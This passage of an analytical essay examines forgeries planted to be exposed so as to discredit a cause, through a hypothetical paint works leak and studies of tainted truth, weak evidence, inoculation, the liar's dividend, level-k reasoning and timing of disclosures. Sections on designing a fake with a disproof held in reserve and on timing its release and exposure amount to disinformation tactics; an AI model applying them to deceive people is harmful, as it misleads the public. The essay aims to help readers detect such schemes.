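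The assumed forgery rates for supporters matter more when the fake's origin is unknown. If supporters forge 3 per cent of the time whether the claim is true or false, the exposed fake raises belief slightly, to 53 per cent. If they forge 1 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 4 per cent when it is false, belief falls to 41 per cent. So the direction of the change depends on rates that nobody has measured. The size of the change depends less on them, and the exposed fake would not justify dropping the claim under any of these assumptions.

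Repeated fakes in support of a claim should lower belief in it more than a single fake does. If different supporters independently forge two documents, the ratio of 1/2 applies twice, and belief falls from 50 to 20 per cent. But ten documents from one forger are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A famous claim also attracts more forgers than an obscure one, whether or not it is true, so its record of fakes should be compared with those of other claims that have had as much publicity and as many supporters. A person who has just read about an embarrassing forgery is unlikely to make that comparison.

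### Spillover onto true information

Psychologists have studied several ways in which people become too skeptical after a warning about false information. In an April 2017 experiment, 434 American adults watched a four-minute video of speeches in the House of Representatives, then read a news article about the speeches. Some read an accurate article, some read one with 11 of 20 details falsified, and some read a vague one without the details. Half of each group then saw a warning that some of the article's information was inaccurate. Finally, everyone took a test on what the speakers in the video had said.

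The accurate article helped people remember. Without the warning, its readers got 72 to 76 per cent of the answers right, compared with 59 per cent for readers of the vague article. With the warning, which was false in their case, they scored 68 to 70 per cent. The researchers call this loss the tainted truth effect. It was statistically significant for only one of the two sets of questions, where it was about 8 percentage points.

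The readers of the falsified article more closely resemble the victims of a plant, because they saw real falsehoods next to nine true details. The warning lowered their scores on the true details by about 4 points, too small a difference to rule out chance. All the warned groups rated the article as less credible, but most of them kept most of what they had correctly learned from it.

Some of the loss was also reasonable. The warning didn't tell readers which details were wrong, so they had grounds to doubt each of them. By contrast, when a newspaper proves that one laboratory report is a forgery, its readers know which document to discard. The experiment also measured people's memory of a video rather than their belief in a disputed claim, so it resembles the last step of planting a fake but doesn't test it.

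The warning only partly protected readers from the falsehoods. Readers of the falsified article chose the false answer 33 per cent of the time without a warning and 25 per cent of the time with one. Readers of the vague article, who had never seen the false details, chose those answers 18 per cent of the time, so the warning removed about half of the falsified article's effect. Anyone who plants a fabrication therefore risks that some of the audience will go on believing it after it is exposed. In the paint works example, townspeople could still vaguely remember the manager's false figure of forty times the legal limit.

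A larger set of experiments in the autumn of 2022 tested whether efforts against misinformation make people doubt true statements on other subjects. The researchers recruited 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Most participants saw an imitation Facebook page with two posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news, or news coverage of misinformation. They then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

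In the United States, the fact-checks lowered ratings of the false statements by about 0.35 points, but four of the six kinds of post also lowered ratings of the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four of the six kinds lowered ratings of the true statements by 0.13 to 0.16 points. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong. When the American participants answered again a week later, both the useful and harmful effects had disappeared.

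A tenth of a point is a small loss, but the researchers reasonably worry that it could outweigh the benefit, because people see far more true news than false news. Clayton and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, had similarly found that a general warning before a list of headlines made true headlines less believable as well as false ones. These experiments show that talk of misinformation can make people vaguely suspicious of news in general. Someone who plants a fake wants people to suspect one particular cause, and the experiments didn't test for that, because no participant saw a cause whose supporters had apparently been caught with a forgery.

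Spillover can also increase belief. When fact-checkers label some false headlines and miss others, readers find the unlabelled false ones more believable, apparently because they assume somebody has checked them. Exposing one forged document about the paint works might therefore make people more confident in the others. That confidence would be justified if somebody had examined those documents too.

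### Weak evidence that backfires

A plant also depends on people treating bad evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, found that people do this even when the evidence is genuine but weak. One of their questions asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025 (Brown University, 2011). Participants who first read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower answers than those who had not read about the bill. Yet other people who saw the sentence about the bill on its own rated it as favourable evidence.

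The psychologists called this the weak evidence effect and ran five experiments on it. In two of them, participants could take a guaranteed $10 or gamble on winning $30 if a prediction came true. One prediction was that the Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010. As an example of the weak evidence, New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) cites the Denver Post's endorsement of a Republican candidate in a close race in Colorado. Participants who saw such evidence were less willing to gamble.

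Fernbach and his colleagues think the effect is a mistake that happens because people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget the others. Someone who reads about a $250 tax credit thinks about whether $250 would persuade many drivers, and overlooks better reasons, such as the price of petrol, that they would have thought of if they had read nothing.

A commenter on the web post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* disagreed, citing Yudkowsky's essay on filtered evidence. If someone who wants to convince you offers only a weak reason, you can infer that he has no better one. Ulrike Hahn, a psychologist then at Cardiff University, and her co-authors made a similar argument about faint praise. A reference that calls a candidate punctual and polite lowers the reader's opinion of him if the reader assumes the referee would have mentioned anything more impressive. Their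 Bayesian model included this assumption and fitted the judgments in their experiment well.

The two explanations make different predictions, because only the second depends on what people expect of the person presenting the evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game. Two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick.

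Of the 804 people who signed up, 723 completed the task properly. They first said which stick from an example set they expected each contestant to show. Then they played the judge and rated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the average was above five inches.

In the important case, a contestant wants the judge to say "longer" but shows a stick of only six inches. Two thirds of the participants (485 people) had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. They rated the contestant's side 34.7 out of 100 on average, well below the neutral 50, while the other 238 averaged 50.1. So weak evidence backfired only among people who thought it was the best the contestant had.

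Those people were reasoning well. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine, and the contestant always shows the longest, a six-inch stick means that none is longer. The expected average is then about 3.8 inches, so the stick is strong evidence for "shorter". If the contestant instead picks a stick at random and it is six inches long, the expected average is 5.2 inches, so the stick is slight evidence for "longer".

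Barnett and colleagues describe the contestant's choice with a formula. Let w be the true state of the world, w* the conclusion he wants the judge to reach, and u the evidence he shows. He scores each possible u as follows, and is more likely to choose one with a higher score:

U(u) = ln P(w | u) + β ln P(w* | u)

The probabilities are those of a naive judge, who takes the evidence at face value, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is higher for evidence that leads the judge towards the truth, and the second is higher for evidence that leads her towards his preferred conclusion. The number β measures how much he cares about persuading her. A less naive judge takes both terms into account when she reasons back from the evidence, like the vigilant listener in Oktar and colleagues' model.

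To do that, she has to know w*, what the contestant wants. The rules of the game told her this, but someone who plants a fake hides it. The town treats the laboratory report as the best evidence the residents had, when it is as if the contestant who wants "shorter" had secretly chosen the stick his rival shows.

The game therefore tests the inference that a planted fake exploits, although it involves no forgery or exposure, and it is clear who is on which side. It is better evidence for this purpose than the original experiments. Another of those experiments concerned whether milk in a fridge would spoil, and the weak evidence was a half-hour power cut. Nobody was trying to persuade anyone about the milk, so forgetting other causes seems a more natural explanation there. Each explanation could be right in different situations.

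### Inoculation with weakened arguments

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a weakened argument could prepare people to resist a stronger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body by exposing it to a weakened germ. He tested the idea on beliefs that hardly anyone had heard questioned, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal.

In a 1961 experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, students rated their agreement with such beliefs on a 15-point scale. Students who read no attack on a belief gave it an average rating of 12.6, and those who read a strong attack gave it 6.6. Reading arguments for the belief before the attack helped very little, as the average still fell to 7.4. It fell only to 10.3 among students who had first read some arguments against the belief together with refutations of them.

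Another experiment by Papageorgis and McGuire is more relevant to planted fakes. They showed students refutations of some arguments against a belief, then attacked the belief with different arguments. The refutations protected the belief nearly as well as they did when the attack repeated the refuted arguments. Seeing some bad arguments fail apparently made the students more resistant to others that nobody had refuted.

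A planted forgery would work the same way on a town councillor who trusts the paint works. The forged report is a weak attack on that trust, and the exposure is the refutation. When the real readings arrive, she is ready to dismiss them. But McGuire's students knew they were reading arguments and counterarguments, and nobody told them the opposing side had been dishonest. McGuire also chose beliefs that people had never had to defend, whereas the councillor has been hearing about the river for months. Inoculation is therefore an analogy for the forgery's effect on later evidence, and it fits best for people who have not thought much about the dispute.

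### Calling true evidence fake

The experiments mentioned earlier, on more than 15,000 Americans, come from *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five surveys, participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. He either stressed how hard it is to know what is true, or blamed his opponents and called on his supporters to rally.

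Both responses increased support for the politician when participants read about the scandal in a written report, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They had little effect when participants had seen the scandal on video. They also didn't reduce general trust in the media, which counts against the idea that falsely calling a story fake always does wider damage.

The politicians in these experiments had only their own word that a story was false, while the manager of the paint works can also point to a proven forgery that appears to come from the same side. The residents' next piece of evidence would therefore probably lose more credibility than the scandal stories did, especially if it is another paper document rather than a video of solvent running into the river. But Schiff, Schiff and Bueno did not show participants an exposed forgery first, so their results don't show how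 much a planted forgery adds to a bare denial.

### An experiment on the whole scheme

No published experiment seems to have followed a planted fake through to its last step. Researchers could run one using the river town case. All participants would read the same genuine water readings, but everyone outside a control group would first see the forged laboratory report and the proof that it was forged. The researchers would tell some of them that a resident had typed it, others that the manager had, and leave the rest to guess. All participants would then say how much they trusted the genuine readings and how likely they thought the leak was.

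Comparing the people who had to guess with those who never saw the forgery would show how much damage a planted forgery does while its origin is secret. Participants would also need to estimate who forged the report and how often each side forges, because a fall in belief could be reasonable if they think supporters usually forge when they have nothing better. Finally, the researchers could tell the people who had to guess that the manager did it, then repeat all the questions. If their belief in the leak did not return to at least the level of the group that never saw the forgery, the manager would have gained from the scheme even after being caught.

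## Second-order deception and where to stop

Payments and dated records can reveal who made a fake, but a careful forger can fake those too. A resident who typed the laboratory report could plant clues that point to the manager of the paint works. If the manager typed it, he could claim after getting caught that a resident had framed him.

*Second-order deception* relies on what the target believes about deception. A planted forgery is one example, because it works only if the town recognises that the report is fake and then draws the wrong conclusion about who faked it.

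### Four levels

From the simplest to the most elaborate, the possible stories behind the laboratory report are:

1. *A fake meant to be believed.* A resident types the report and hopes that nobody checks the letterhead. The altered document from David Satter's mailbox is a real example.
2. *A fake meant to be found out.* The manager types the report and waits to expose it. This is a plant, and Project Alpha is the best-documented case.
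3. *A supporter's fake excused as a plant.* A resident types the report and blames the manager when the town finds out. There is no proven case. The men who promoted the forged complaint against Chuck Schumer did say that a hoaxer had supplied it, but nobody has identified the forger, so they may have been right.
4. *A fake dressed up as an opponent's plant.* A resident types the report on paper stolen from the works, so that the town will discover the forgery, trace the paper and blame the manager. This level is only hypothetical. The closest parallel is stage magic: Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, mention conjurers who lead the audience to suspect one kind of cheating so that it misses the real trick.

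A resident can blame the manager afterwards without any preparation, so false excuses are probably much more common than the lack of proven cases suggests. Framing him takes planning, and if the attempt failed, the resident would look worse than if they had only forged a report.

### How visible the flaw should be

A plant succeeds only if a carrier accepts it and the public later rejects it:

P(success) = P(a carrier accepts it) × P(the public later rejects it, if a carrier accepted it)

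A more visible flaw lowers the first probability and raises the second. Let v be the visibility of the flaw, from 0 to 1, and suppose the first probability is 1 − v and the second is v. The chance of success is then v(1 − v), which is at most 25 per cent, when v is one half.

The manager can do better if the exposure doesn't depend on anybody noticing the flaw. He can make the report plausible and privately keep the proof that it is false. The following figures are invented:

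| Design of the fake | Carrier accepts it | Public later rejects it | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle flaw | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Gross flaw | 5% | 99% | 5% |
| Plausible, with the disproof held in reserve | 50% | 95% | 48% |

The false accuser who approached the Washington Post fits the last row, since Project Veritas could have revealed who she was whenever it liked.

Crudeness is therefore weak evidence of a plant, and might even count slightly against one, because a competent planter avoids gross flaws.

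One experiment suggests the opposite. Zhou, Jenkins and Zhu (2023), in *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception*, filmed 40 Chinese students playing the end of a card game. Each student had two cards left, one of them the joker, and told an opponent that a card was "safe". The student was either telling the truth and hoping to be believed, lying, or telling the truth and hoping the opponent would think it was a lie.

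Students who wanted to be disbelieved overacted. Thirteen measures of their facial movement were stronger than when they were plainly telling the truth, but only two were stronger when they were really lying. They also used stereotyped signs of lying, such as looking away, that didn't match how they looked when they lied. Similarly, someone who wants a document to be recognised as a fake might fill it with what people imagine fakes contain, like the comedy names in the supposed Macron campaign email. But unlike the students, who wanted disbelief immediately, the manager needs the residents to believe the report first, so overacting at that stage would ruin his plan.

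A disproof held in reserve is stronger evidence that a forgery was planted. Suppose a manager who planted the report had a 90 per cent chance of requesting the record of the laboratory's closure before the report appeared, and an innocent manager had a 3 per cent chance. An early request is then 30 times as likely if the manager planted the report. If one in seven exposed forgeries is planted, the request raises the probability that this one was from 14 to 83 per cent. The 3 per cent would be much too low if the works had been the laboratory's customer, because the manager would then have had an ordinary reason to ask what had happened to it.

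### The cost of getting caught

The manager also has to consider what happens if the town identifies him. His average payoff is:

gain × P(success) − cost of being identified × P(being identified)

Producing the disproof draws attention to him. Suppose the town identifies him 10 per cent of the time if he does this, but 2 per cent of the time if he plants a subtle flaw and lets somebody else find it. With the success rates in the table, the reserved disproof is the better plan until the penalty for being identified reaches about 3.7 times the gain. If the penalty is five times the gain, he loses on average with the reserved disproof but still gains with the subtle flaw. Above nine times, he loses on average with either plan.

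A company that could lose its licence should therefore be more reluctant to plant a forgery than an activist group that lives on publicity. James Randi stood to gain from exposure, since he wanted everyone to know that he was behind Project Alpha. Anyone who accuses a large organisation of planting an embarrassing fake should be able to explain what it stood to gain that was worth the risk. The accusation is implausible if all the organisation stood to gain was one day of bad news for its critics.

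### How many steps people think ahead

*Level-k reasoning* describes how far people think ahead in a game. A level-0 player ignores what the others are thinking, a level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0, and so on. For example, suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. Someone who continued this reasoning forever would pick 0, and would lose to a player who correctly guessed where the others had stopped.

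A reader of the laboratory report can go through the same steps. At first she believes the report. Then she asks who would want to invent it, and suspects a resident. Then she asks who would want her to suspect a resident, and thinks of the manager. Next she wonders whether a resident is framing the manager. Each deception works only on people who stop at a particular step. The manager's plan needs residents who believe the report and townspeople who stop at suspecting a resident. A resident's plan to frame the manager fails if the town would never suspect him. Readers can therefore go wrong by thinking too many steps ahead as well as too few.

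Language researchers use a similar ladder of speakers and listeners. Suppose an official says that "some" of the river samples were clean, and a resident had thought it equally likely that all or only some were. A naive listener stays at 50 per cent for "only some", because the statement is true in both cases. A slightly smarter listener remembers that the official could also have said "all". If he picks at random among true statements, he would say "some" half the time when all the samples were clean and every time when only some were, so her probability for "only some" rises to 67 per cent.

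A still smarter listener assumes that the official chooses his words to inform a naive listener:

S(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)

L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) P(w)

Here w is the true state of the samples, u is the statement, L₀ is the naive listener's belief, S is the speaker's choice of words, and L₁ is the smarter listener's belief. If all the samples were clean, this official would say "all" two thirds of the time, so hearing "some" raises the smarter listener's probability that only some were clean to 75 per cent. Another round of the same reasoning raises it to 83 per cent. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* builds its model of motives on the same recursion.

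When speaker and listener want the same thing, as here, extra steps of reasoning all lead to the same answer and matter less and less, but when their interests conflict, each step can reverse the answer. In the card game, an opponent who hears "safe" should take the card if the student is honest, refuse it if the student is lying, and take it if the student expects to be disbelieved, so the right choice depends on the number of steps, which nobody can observe.

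### What the experiments find

Most people stop early. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) limits its model of a news reader to two steps, citing a 2004 finding that players of strategic games rarely go further. It predicts that readers who take fewer steps than a message requires will fall back on a simpler interpretation. People may take even fewer steps in ordinary conversation. Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2024) cite a 2016 study by Franke and Degen in which most participants were best described as listeners who assume that the speaker picks a true statement at random.

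Mayn, Loy and Demberg found in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* that listeners interpret an ambiguous message differently depending on how well they think the speaker can reason. Townspeople who think the manager is a fool may therefore never suspect him of planting anything.

Second-order deception takes only two steps of reasoning, and one experiment suggests that it comes easily. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015) had people play 90 short games in a brain scanner. In each game, the sender saw how much money two colours would pay each player and told a receiver which colour paid the receiver more. The receiver saw only the message and picked a colour. When the players' interests conflicted, senders expected the receiver to disbelieve 59.3 per cent of their true messages. Volz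 and colleagues count all of these messages as deception by telling the truth.

That figure is probably too high. When both players would earn more from the same colour, senders expected disbelief for 31.7 per cent of their true messages, although disbelief would have cost them money. Many must simply have expected distrust. Volz and colleagues also excluded four people who had deceived too rarely to analyse, which makes deception look more common than it was. The same confusion arises with forgeries, since a forger who expects exposure doesn't necessarily want it.

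The experiment also left out the combination most like a planted fabrication, a false message that the sender expects the receiver to disbelieve. This was reasonable with only two colours, because a receiver who disbelieves a false message picks the colour that pays her more. But in the river town, people who disbelieve the report can still be wrong about who wrote it.

Listeners seem to be worse at this than speakers. *Selective truths* (Ke Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners fail to guard against inferences that speakers can exploit, according to a brief summary in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026). An earlier computer model, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why guarding against them isn't always worthwhile. The simulated speakers told only the truth but chose which truths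 to tell, like a drug company's researcher who reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. Listeners who assumed good intentions learned quickly from helpful speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners considered what else the speaker could have said. They worked out the truth more accurately, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade them, but needed more statements to do it.

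Selective truth-telling is simpler than a planted forgery because the listener knows who is speaking, so people who miss it will probably miss a planted forgery too.

### The regress

Once a reader suspects that a fabrication was planted, she can interpret any evidence against that suspicion as part of the plan. Suppose the manager first requested the closure record two days after the newspaper printed the report. This suggests he is innocent, but a resident convinced of his guilt replies that a clever manager would have found out earlier some other way and made the late request as an alibi.

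She may be right, but she has to account for how unlikely that is. Suppose that one planter in ten would stage such a request, and that an innocent manager would make a late request 90 per cent of the time. The late request is then nine times as likely from an innocent manager as from a planter. If the odds of a plant were 1 to 6 before the request, they fall to 1 to 54, or about 2 per cent.

The resident might object that her theory was always about a clever manager, who would certainly have staged the request. But only a tenth of planters are that clever, so the odds of this theory start lower, at 1 to 60. The late request barely changes them, to 1 to 54. She reaches the same answer either way. She would be wrong to start with the odds for any planter and then judge the evidence as if every planter were clever.

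More thinking can't remove the problem entirely. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains that someone who thinks a limited number of steps ahead can't accurately model an opponent who thinks further, but can still notice when the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit expectations. The paper's simulated players watch for such mismatches and, on finding one, stop relying on their model of the opponent and act defensively, even if that lowers their immediate payoff. In one of the two games tested, a player repeatedly offers to split some money with another, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Deeper-thinking opponents exploited players with this check less, and the outcomes were more equal.

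A reader can do much the same by giving a suspicious document no weight, without deciding who is behind it. But Alon and colleagues warn that an oversensitive alarm leads people to see deception everywhere, and that an opponent who thinks more deeply can exploit it. If the manager knows that the town ignores any document that looks odd, he can get a genuine water reading ignored by making it look odd.

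### A stopping rule

Everyone has to stop somewhere, so it helps to have a rule. A reader should add a level of deception only if it meets two conditions:

- It predicts something observable that the simpler explanation does not.
- Finding that thing would change the verdict on the item, the underlying claim or the origin.

She should write down the prediction before she looks, since almost any theory can be made to fit afterwards.

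The suspicion that Russian debunkers had made the "Ukrainian" fakes themselves passes both tests. It implies that some of the debunking videos should contain the same clip twice. Two of them did, and this changed the verdict on who made the fakes.

The suggestion that Léo Taxil's confession was itself a hoax is a harder case. It could mean that Palladism was real, but then the bishop of Charleston should have found the rooms Taxil described. It could also mean that Taxil had wanted only money and claimed at the end that he had planned it all as a joke. That would change the verdict on the origin, and people could have tested it in 1897 by questioning the old friends he named as witnesses. Without their testimony, it is sensible to leave the question open.

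Now suppose the laboratory report turns out to be on the works' own paper. The manager looks guilty, but a resident may have stolen the paper to frame him. The difference matters because proof that the manager planted the report would make the leak more probable, while proof that a resident forged it would make it less probable. A resident could only have framed him with access to his stationery. That theory deserves investigation if a resident used to clean his office, but if nobody outside the works could have obtained the paper, the reader should settle on the explanation that the manager planted the report.

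She could go on to suppose that the manager used his own paper so that people would think someone had framed him. She would then expect to find the same paper, and would again conclude that the manager did it. Under the rule, she should stop before this level because it adds nothing that anyone could check.

Evidence is especially useful when the suspected framer could not have produced it, because it can't then be a further layer of the framer's deception. A resident can steal a sheet of paper, for example, but would find it much harder to insert a dated request into a public registry's files.

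It also helps to look for the smallest deception that would explain the evidence. Conradie and colleagues name their principle after an Assyrian king whose annals exaggerated his victories. The historian Baruch Halpern asks what is the least the king could have done to justify such boasts, so the conquest of a territory may have been the burning of a grain field. Halpern assumes that the king could not invent a campaign from nothing. An anonymous laboratory report could be entirely invented, so his method can't show that the river contains even a little solvent. But we can still prefer the smaller of two possible plots. A forgery by one resident with an old letterhead requires less deception than a scheme involving a manager, a forger, a messenger and a staged alibi.

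The rule will sometimes keep a reader from finding the truth. A manager who pays in cash, tells nobody and lets a stranger find the flaw may leave no evidence that he framed the residents. But they don't have to assume he is innocent. They can treat the report's origin as unknown and still allow for the chance that he planted it when they judge whether the works is leaking.

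## What the timing of release and exposure shows

Even a manager who pays in cash and tells nobody must choose when to release the forged laboratory report and when to expose it. Others can often date both events, and the dates are evidence of what he wanted.

### The four dates

A fake has up to four dates that matter:

- *Creation*, when somebody makes it.
- *First circulation*, when the maker first posts it or sends it to somebody else.
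- *Pick-up*, when a carrier publicly treats it as real.
- *Exposure*, when somebody publicly shows that it is false.

Suppose the manager types the report on 2 March and sends it to the residents on 10 March. The newspaper prints it on 20 March, and he reveals the laboratory's closure on 18 May. On 1 June the council votes on whether to renew the works' licence, which is the decision he wants to influence. In other disputes the decision might be a verdict or an election.

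Different makers want the exposure at different times:

| Who made the fake | When the maker wants the exposure |
|---|---|
| A supporter who wants people to believe it | Never, or at least not before the decision |
| An opponent who plants it | After a carrier picks it up and before the decision |
| A profiteer | After the buyer has paid |
| A propagandist who debunks his own fake | At the moment of first circulation |

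Forgers who want to be believed are sometimes exposed before the vote. If a stranger exposes a resident's forgery two weeks before the vote, its release and exposure dates will look exactly like those of a fabrication planted to be debunked.

### When to release a scandal

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models how a sender who wants to be believed times the release of information. In its example, an opposition group may come across damaging material about a president seeking re-election. The group knows whether the material is real or fake, meaning whether further investigation is likely to confirm it, but voters don't. The group can release the material immediately, later or never, and wants voters to believe on election day that the president is unfit for office.

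An early release gives journalists more time to investigate, which helps a group with real material and hurts a group with a fake. If voters trusted all releases equally, a group with a fake would wait. Voters know this, so they trust early releases more, which tempts some groups to release a fake early. In equilibrium, groups release real material as soon as they have it, while fakes come out later on average.

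In one version of the model, investigators debunk fakes at a constant rate λ and never debunk real material. Let T be election day, and let m(t) be the voters' belief that the president is unfit immediately after a release at time t. Let m₀ be their belief on election day if the group releases nothing. A group with a fake is willing to release it at time t when

e^(−λ(T−t)) × m(t) / [m(t) + (1 − m(t)) e^(−λ(T−t))] = m₀

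The first factor is the chance that the fake survives until the election, and the fraction is what voters will believe if it does. An earlier release lowers the chance of survival, so m(t) has to be higher to make up for it.

In the example that Gratton and colleagues plot, voters' belief starts at 50 per cent, and a fake released on the first day has an 86 per cent chance of being debunked before the election. Their formulas imply that no fake comes out in the first 46 per cent of the campaign, so voters fully believe anything released in that period. A story released halfway through the campaign brings their belief to 81 per cent. One released three quarters of the way through brings it only to 43 per cent, because the long silence has made voters doubt there is anything to find. A story on the last day leaves it at 34 per cent, the same as no story at all.

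To test the prediction, Gratton and colleagues examined 15 scandals from the first terms of five American presidents, from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush. They counted a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed damaging conduct, and as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was cleared. Most of the fake scandals first appeared in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were spread across the term. The difference was not statistically significant over the whole term (p = 0.114), but it was significant among the ten scandals from the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003).

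The sample is tiny, and the "fake" scandals may have involved few forgeries or none. The data also can't show that anyone held a story back, because opponents may have more reason to make reckless accusations as an election approaches.

People with genuine evidence sometimes wait to release it too. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, model a sender who has true evidence about something that can change, such as whether a river is clean. If the evidence has a verifiable date, the sender releases good news immediately, because waiting can't make it look fresher. Without such a date, a patient sender may hold good news back and later pass it off as new. A resident with a genuine but undated water reading from March might keep it until the week before the vote, so a late release does not prove the reading is false.

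### A sender who wants to be debunked

Gratton and colleagues assume the sender wants people to believe the material. They don't consider a sender who wants it debunked, so the following argument goes beyond their paper.

Suppose that each week there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody discovers the flaw in the laboratory report. A resident who forged the report and releases it 20 weeks before the vote has a 12 per cent chance of reaching the vote undetected. Releasing it two weeks before the vote raises that chance to 81 per cent. A manager who planted the report and is waiting for somebody else to find the flaw does better with an early release. His chance of exposure before the vote is 88 per cent if he releases it 20 weeks ahead and 19 per cent if he releases it two weeks ahead.

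Releasing the report early also earns the manager trust, since the town may reason that anyone with a fake would have waited. Early release gives him everything he wants, while the resident has to choose between credibility and safety from scrutiny.

But he wants the exposure to come close to the vote, because an earlier one would give the residents time to publish genuine readings or find out who framed them. If they have a 10 per cent chance of restoring their reputation each week, an exposure ten weeks before the vote has a 35 per cent chance of still hurting them on the day, compared with 81 per cent for an exposure two weeks before. A manager who holds back the proof of the laboratory's closure can therefore release the report in March and expose it in the middle of May.

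We would expect a planter who controls the exposure to leave a long gap between release and exposure and a short one between exposure and decision. A planter who relies on a stranger to find the flaw can only release the fake early and hope it is found in time, so the date of exposure is weak evidence about him.

If planters are common, people should also trust early releases less than the bombshell model implies. In the example above, voters fully believe anything released in the first part of the campaign, which would be a mistake if some of it came from people who wanted it debunked.

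### The dates in known cases

A woman who falsely accused Roy Moore contacted the Washington Post within hours of its first article about him. She was evidently reacting to the article, but genuine accusers also come forward after publicity. Gratton and colleagues mention that five women accused Donald Trump of sexual assault within a week of a video's release in October 2016. A quick approach is therefore poor evidence that an accuser is a plant.

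It also doesn't show who was working with whom. On the day of her first email, a conservative website spread a false claim that a Post reporter had offered $1,000 for an accusation against Moore. Four days later, an Alabama pastor reported a voicemail in which a man posing as a Post reporter offered money for damaging remarks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The email, the claim and the voicemail could have come from a single conspiracy or from several people who were angry about the same article.

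The Post never printed her story, so no other outlet picked it up. The Post exposed the fabrication about two weeks before the election, but the paper chose that date, so the timing doesn't show what Project Veritas had planned.

In the Macron leak, too, different people controlled different dates. The newest stolen email is from 24 April 2017. The links appeared on a file-sharing site at 7.59 p.m. on 5 May, four hours before the start of a legal ban on campaign statements that lasted until the polls closed. The hackers' timing fits the bombshell model's prediction for weak material, since Macron could not answer during the ban. Jeangène Vilmer argues that the timing also worked against the hackers, because it left little time for the story to spread and made the leak look suspicious. But the timing is not evidence of whether Macron's staff had planted the email full of comedy names, since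 the staff did not choose when the hackers would publish.

An earlier forgery about Macron shows how misleading the dates can be. The forger probably wanted people to believe it and did a bad job, but the timing would also have suited someone who planted it to be debunked. On 3 May, two hours before the final television debate, somebody posted papers online that appeared to show Macron had a secret offshore account. His opponent, Marine Le Pen, hinted at such an account during the debate, and journalists proved the papers false before the vote on 7 May. Macron had even predicted such a rumour on television two weeks earlier, which a suspicious person could take for inside knowledge. But the person who posted the papers wrote that the story might discourage people from voting for Macron, and investigators linked that person to the web infrastructure of an American neo-Nazi site.

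Timing is most revealing for the Russian debunking videos of 2022. An honest fact-check comes after the fake has circulated, but according to ProPublica's *In the Ukraine Conflict, Fake Fact-Checks Are Being Used to Spread Disinformation*, the supposed Ukrainian fakes first appeared in the videos that debunked them. We wouldn't expect this if the fakes had any of the other origins, although a search can miss an earlier copy.

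### Fast exposures and missing dates

People sometimes suspect that a fabrication was planted because it was debunked so quickly. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that fast corrections are common. It covers 1,841 misleading posts that later received a correction through X's Community Notes programme. The median time to the first comment that disputed the post with reasons or evidence was six minutes, while volunteers took a median of 9.7 hours to write the official note.

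The six-minute figure is probably too low. A language model picked out the correcting comments from about 1,200 per post, and misreading a single early comment would make the first correction look faster than it was. The sample also included only posts that attracted corrections, so it doesn't represent all fakes. Even so, a debunk within an hour is normal on a busy platform, and it is suspicious only if it contains something nobody could have found in that time.

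Exposure just before a decision is slightly better evidence of a plant. Suppose 60 per cent of planted fakes are exposed in the last two weeks before a vote, compared with 25 per cent of other fakes, some of which surface then because journalists look harder as the vote approaches. The likelihood ratio is 2.4. If one exposed forgery in seven is a plant, this timing raises the probability that a given forgery is one from 14 to 29 per cent, which is enough to justify checking the manager's records but not accusing him.

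All of this assumes that the dates are right. The Macron files apparently first appeared on an online library site on the morning of 5 May, but the original pages are gone, so nobody can confirm the time. According to their metadata, the forged bank papers were last changed at 10.27 a.m. on the day they were posted, but the Bulgarian site that analysed the metadata warned that it could have been manipulated.

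Missing dates are a problem for ordinary web pages too. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to date 5,565 pieces of web evidence from a standard collection of fact-checks. They found a reasonably trustworthy publication date for only 40 per cent. For another 40 per cent they had only the date an archive saved a copy, and they had no date for the rest.

An archived copy proves that a page existed by the date it was saved, but the page may be older. If an archive saved a Ukrainian fake before the Russian debunk appeared, the debunk was responding to a fake that already existed. If the earliest copy is from a week after the debunk, the fake may still have circulated first.

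### When an AI system has only half the story

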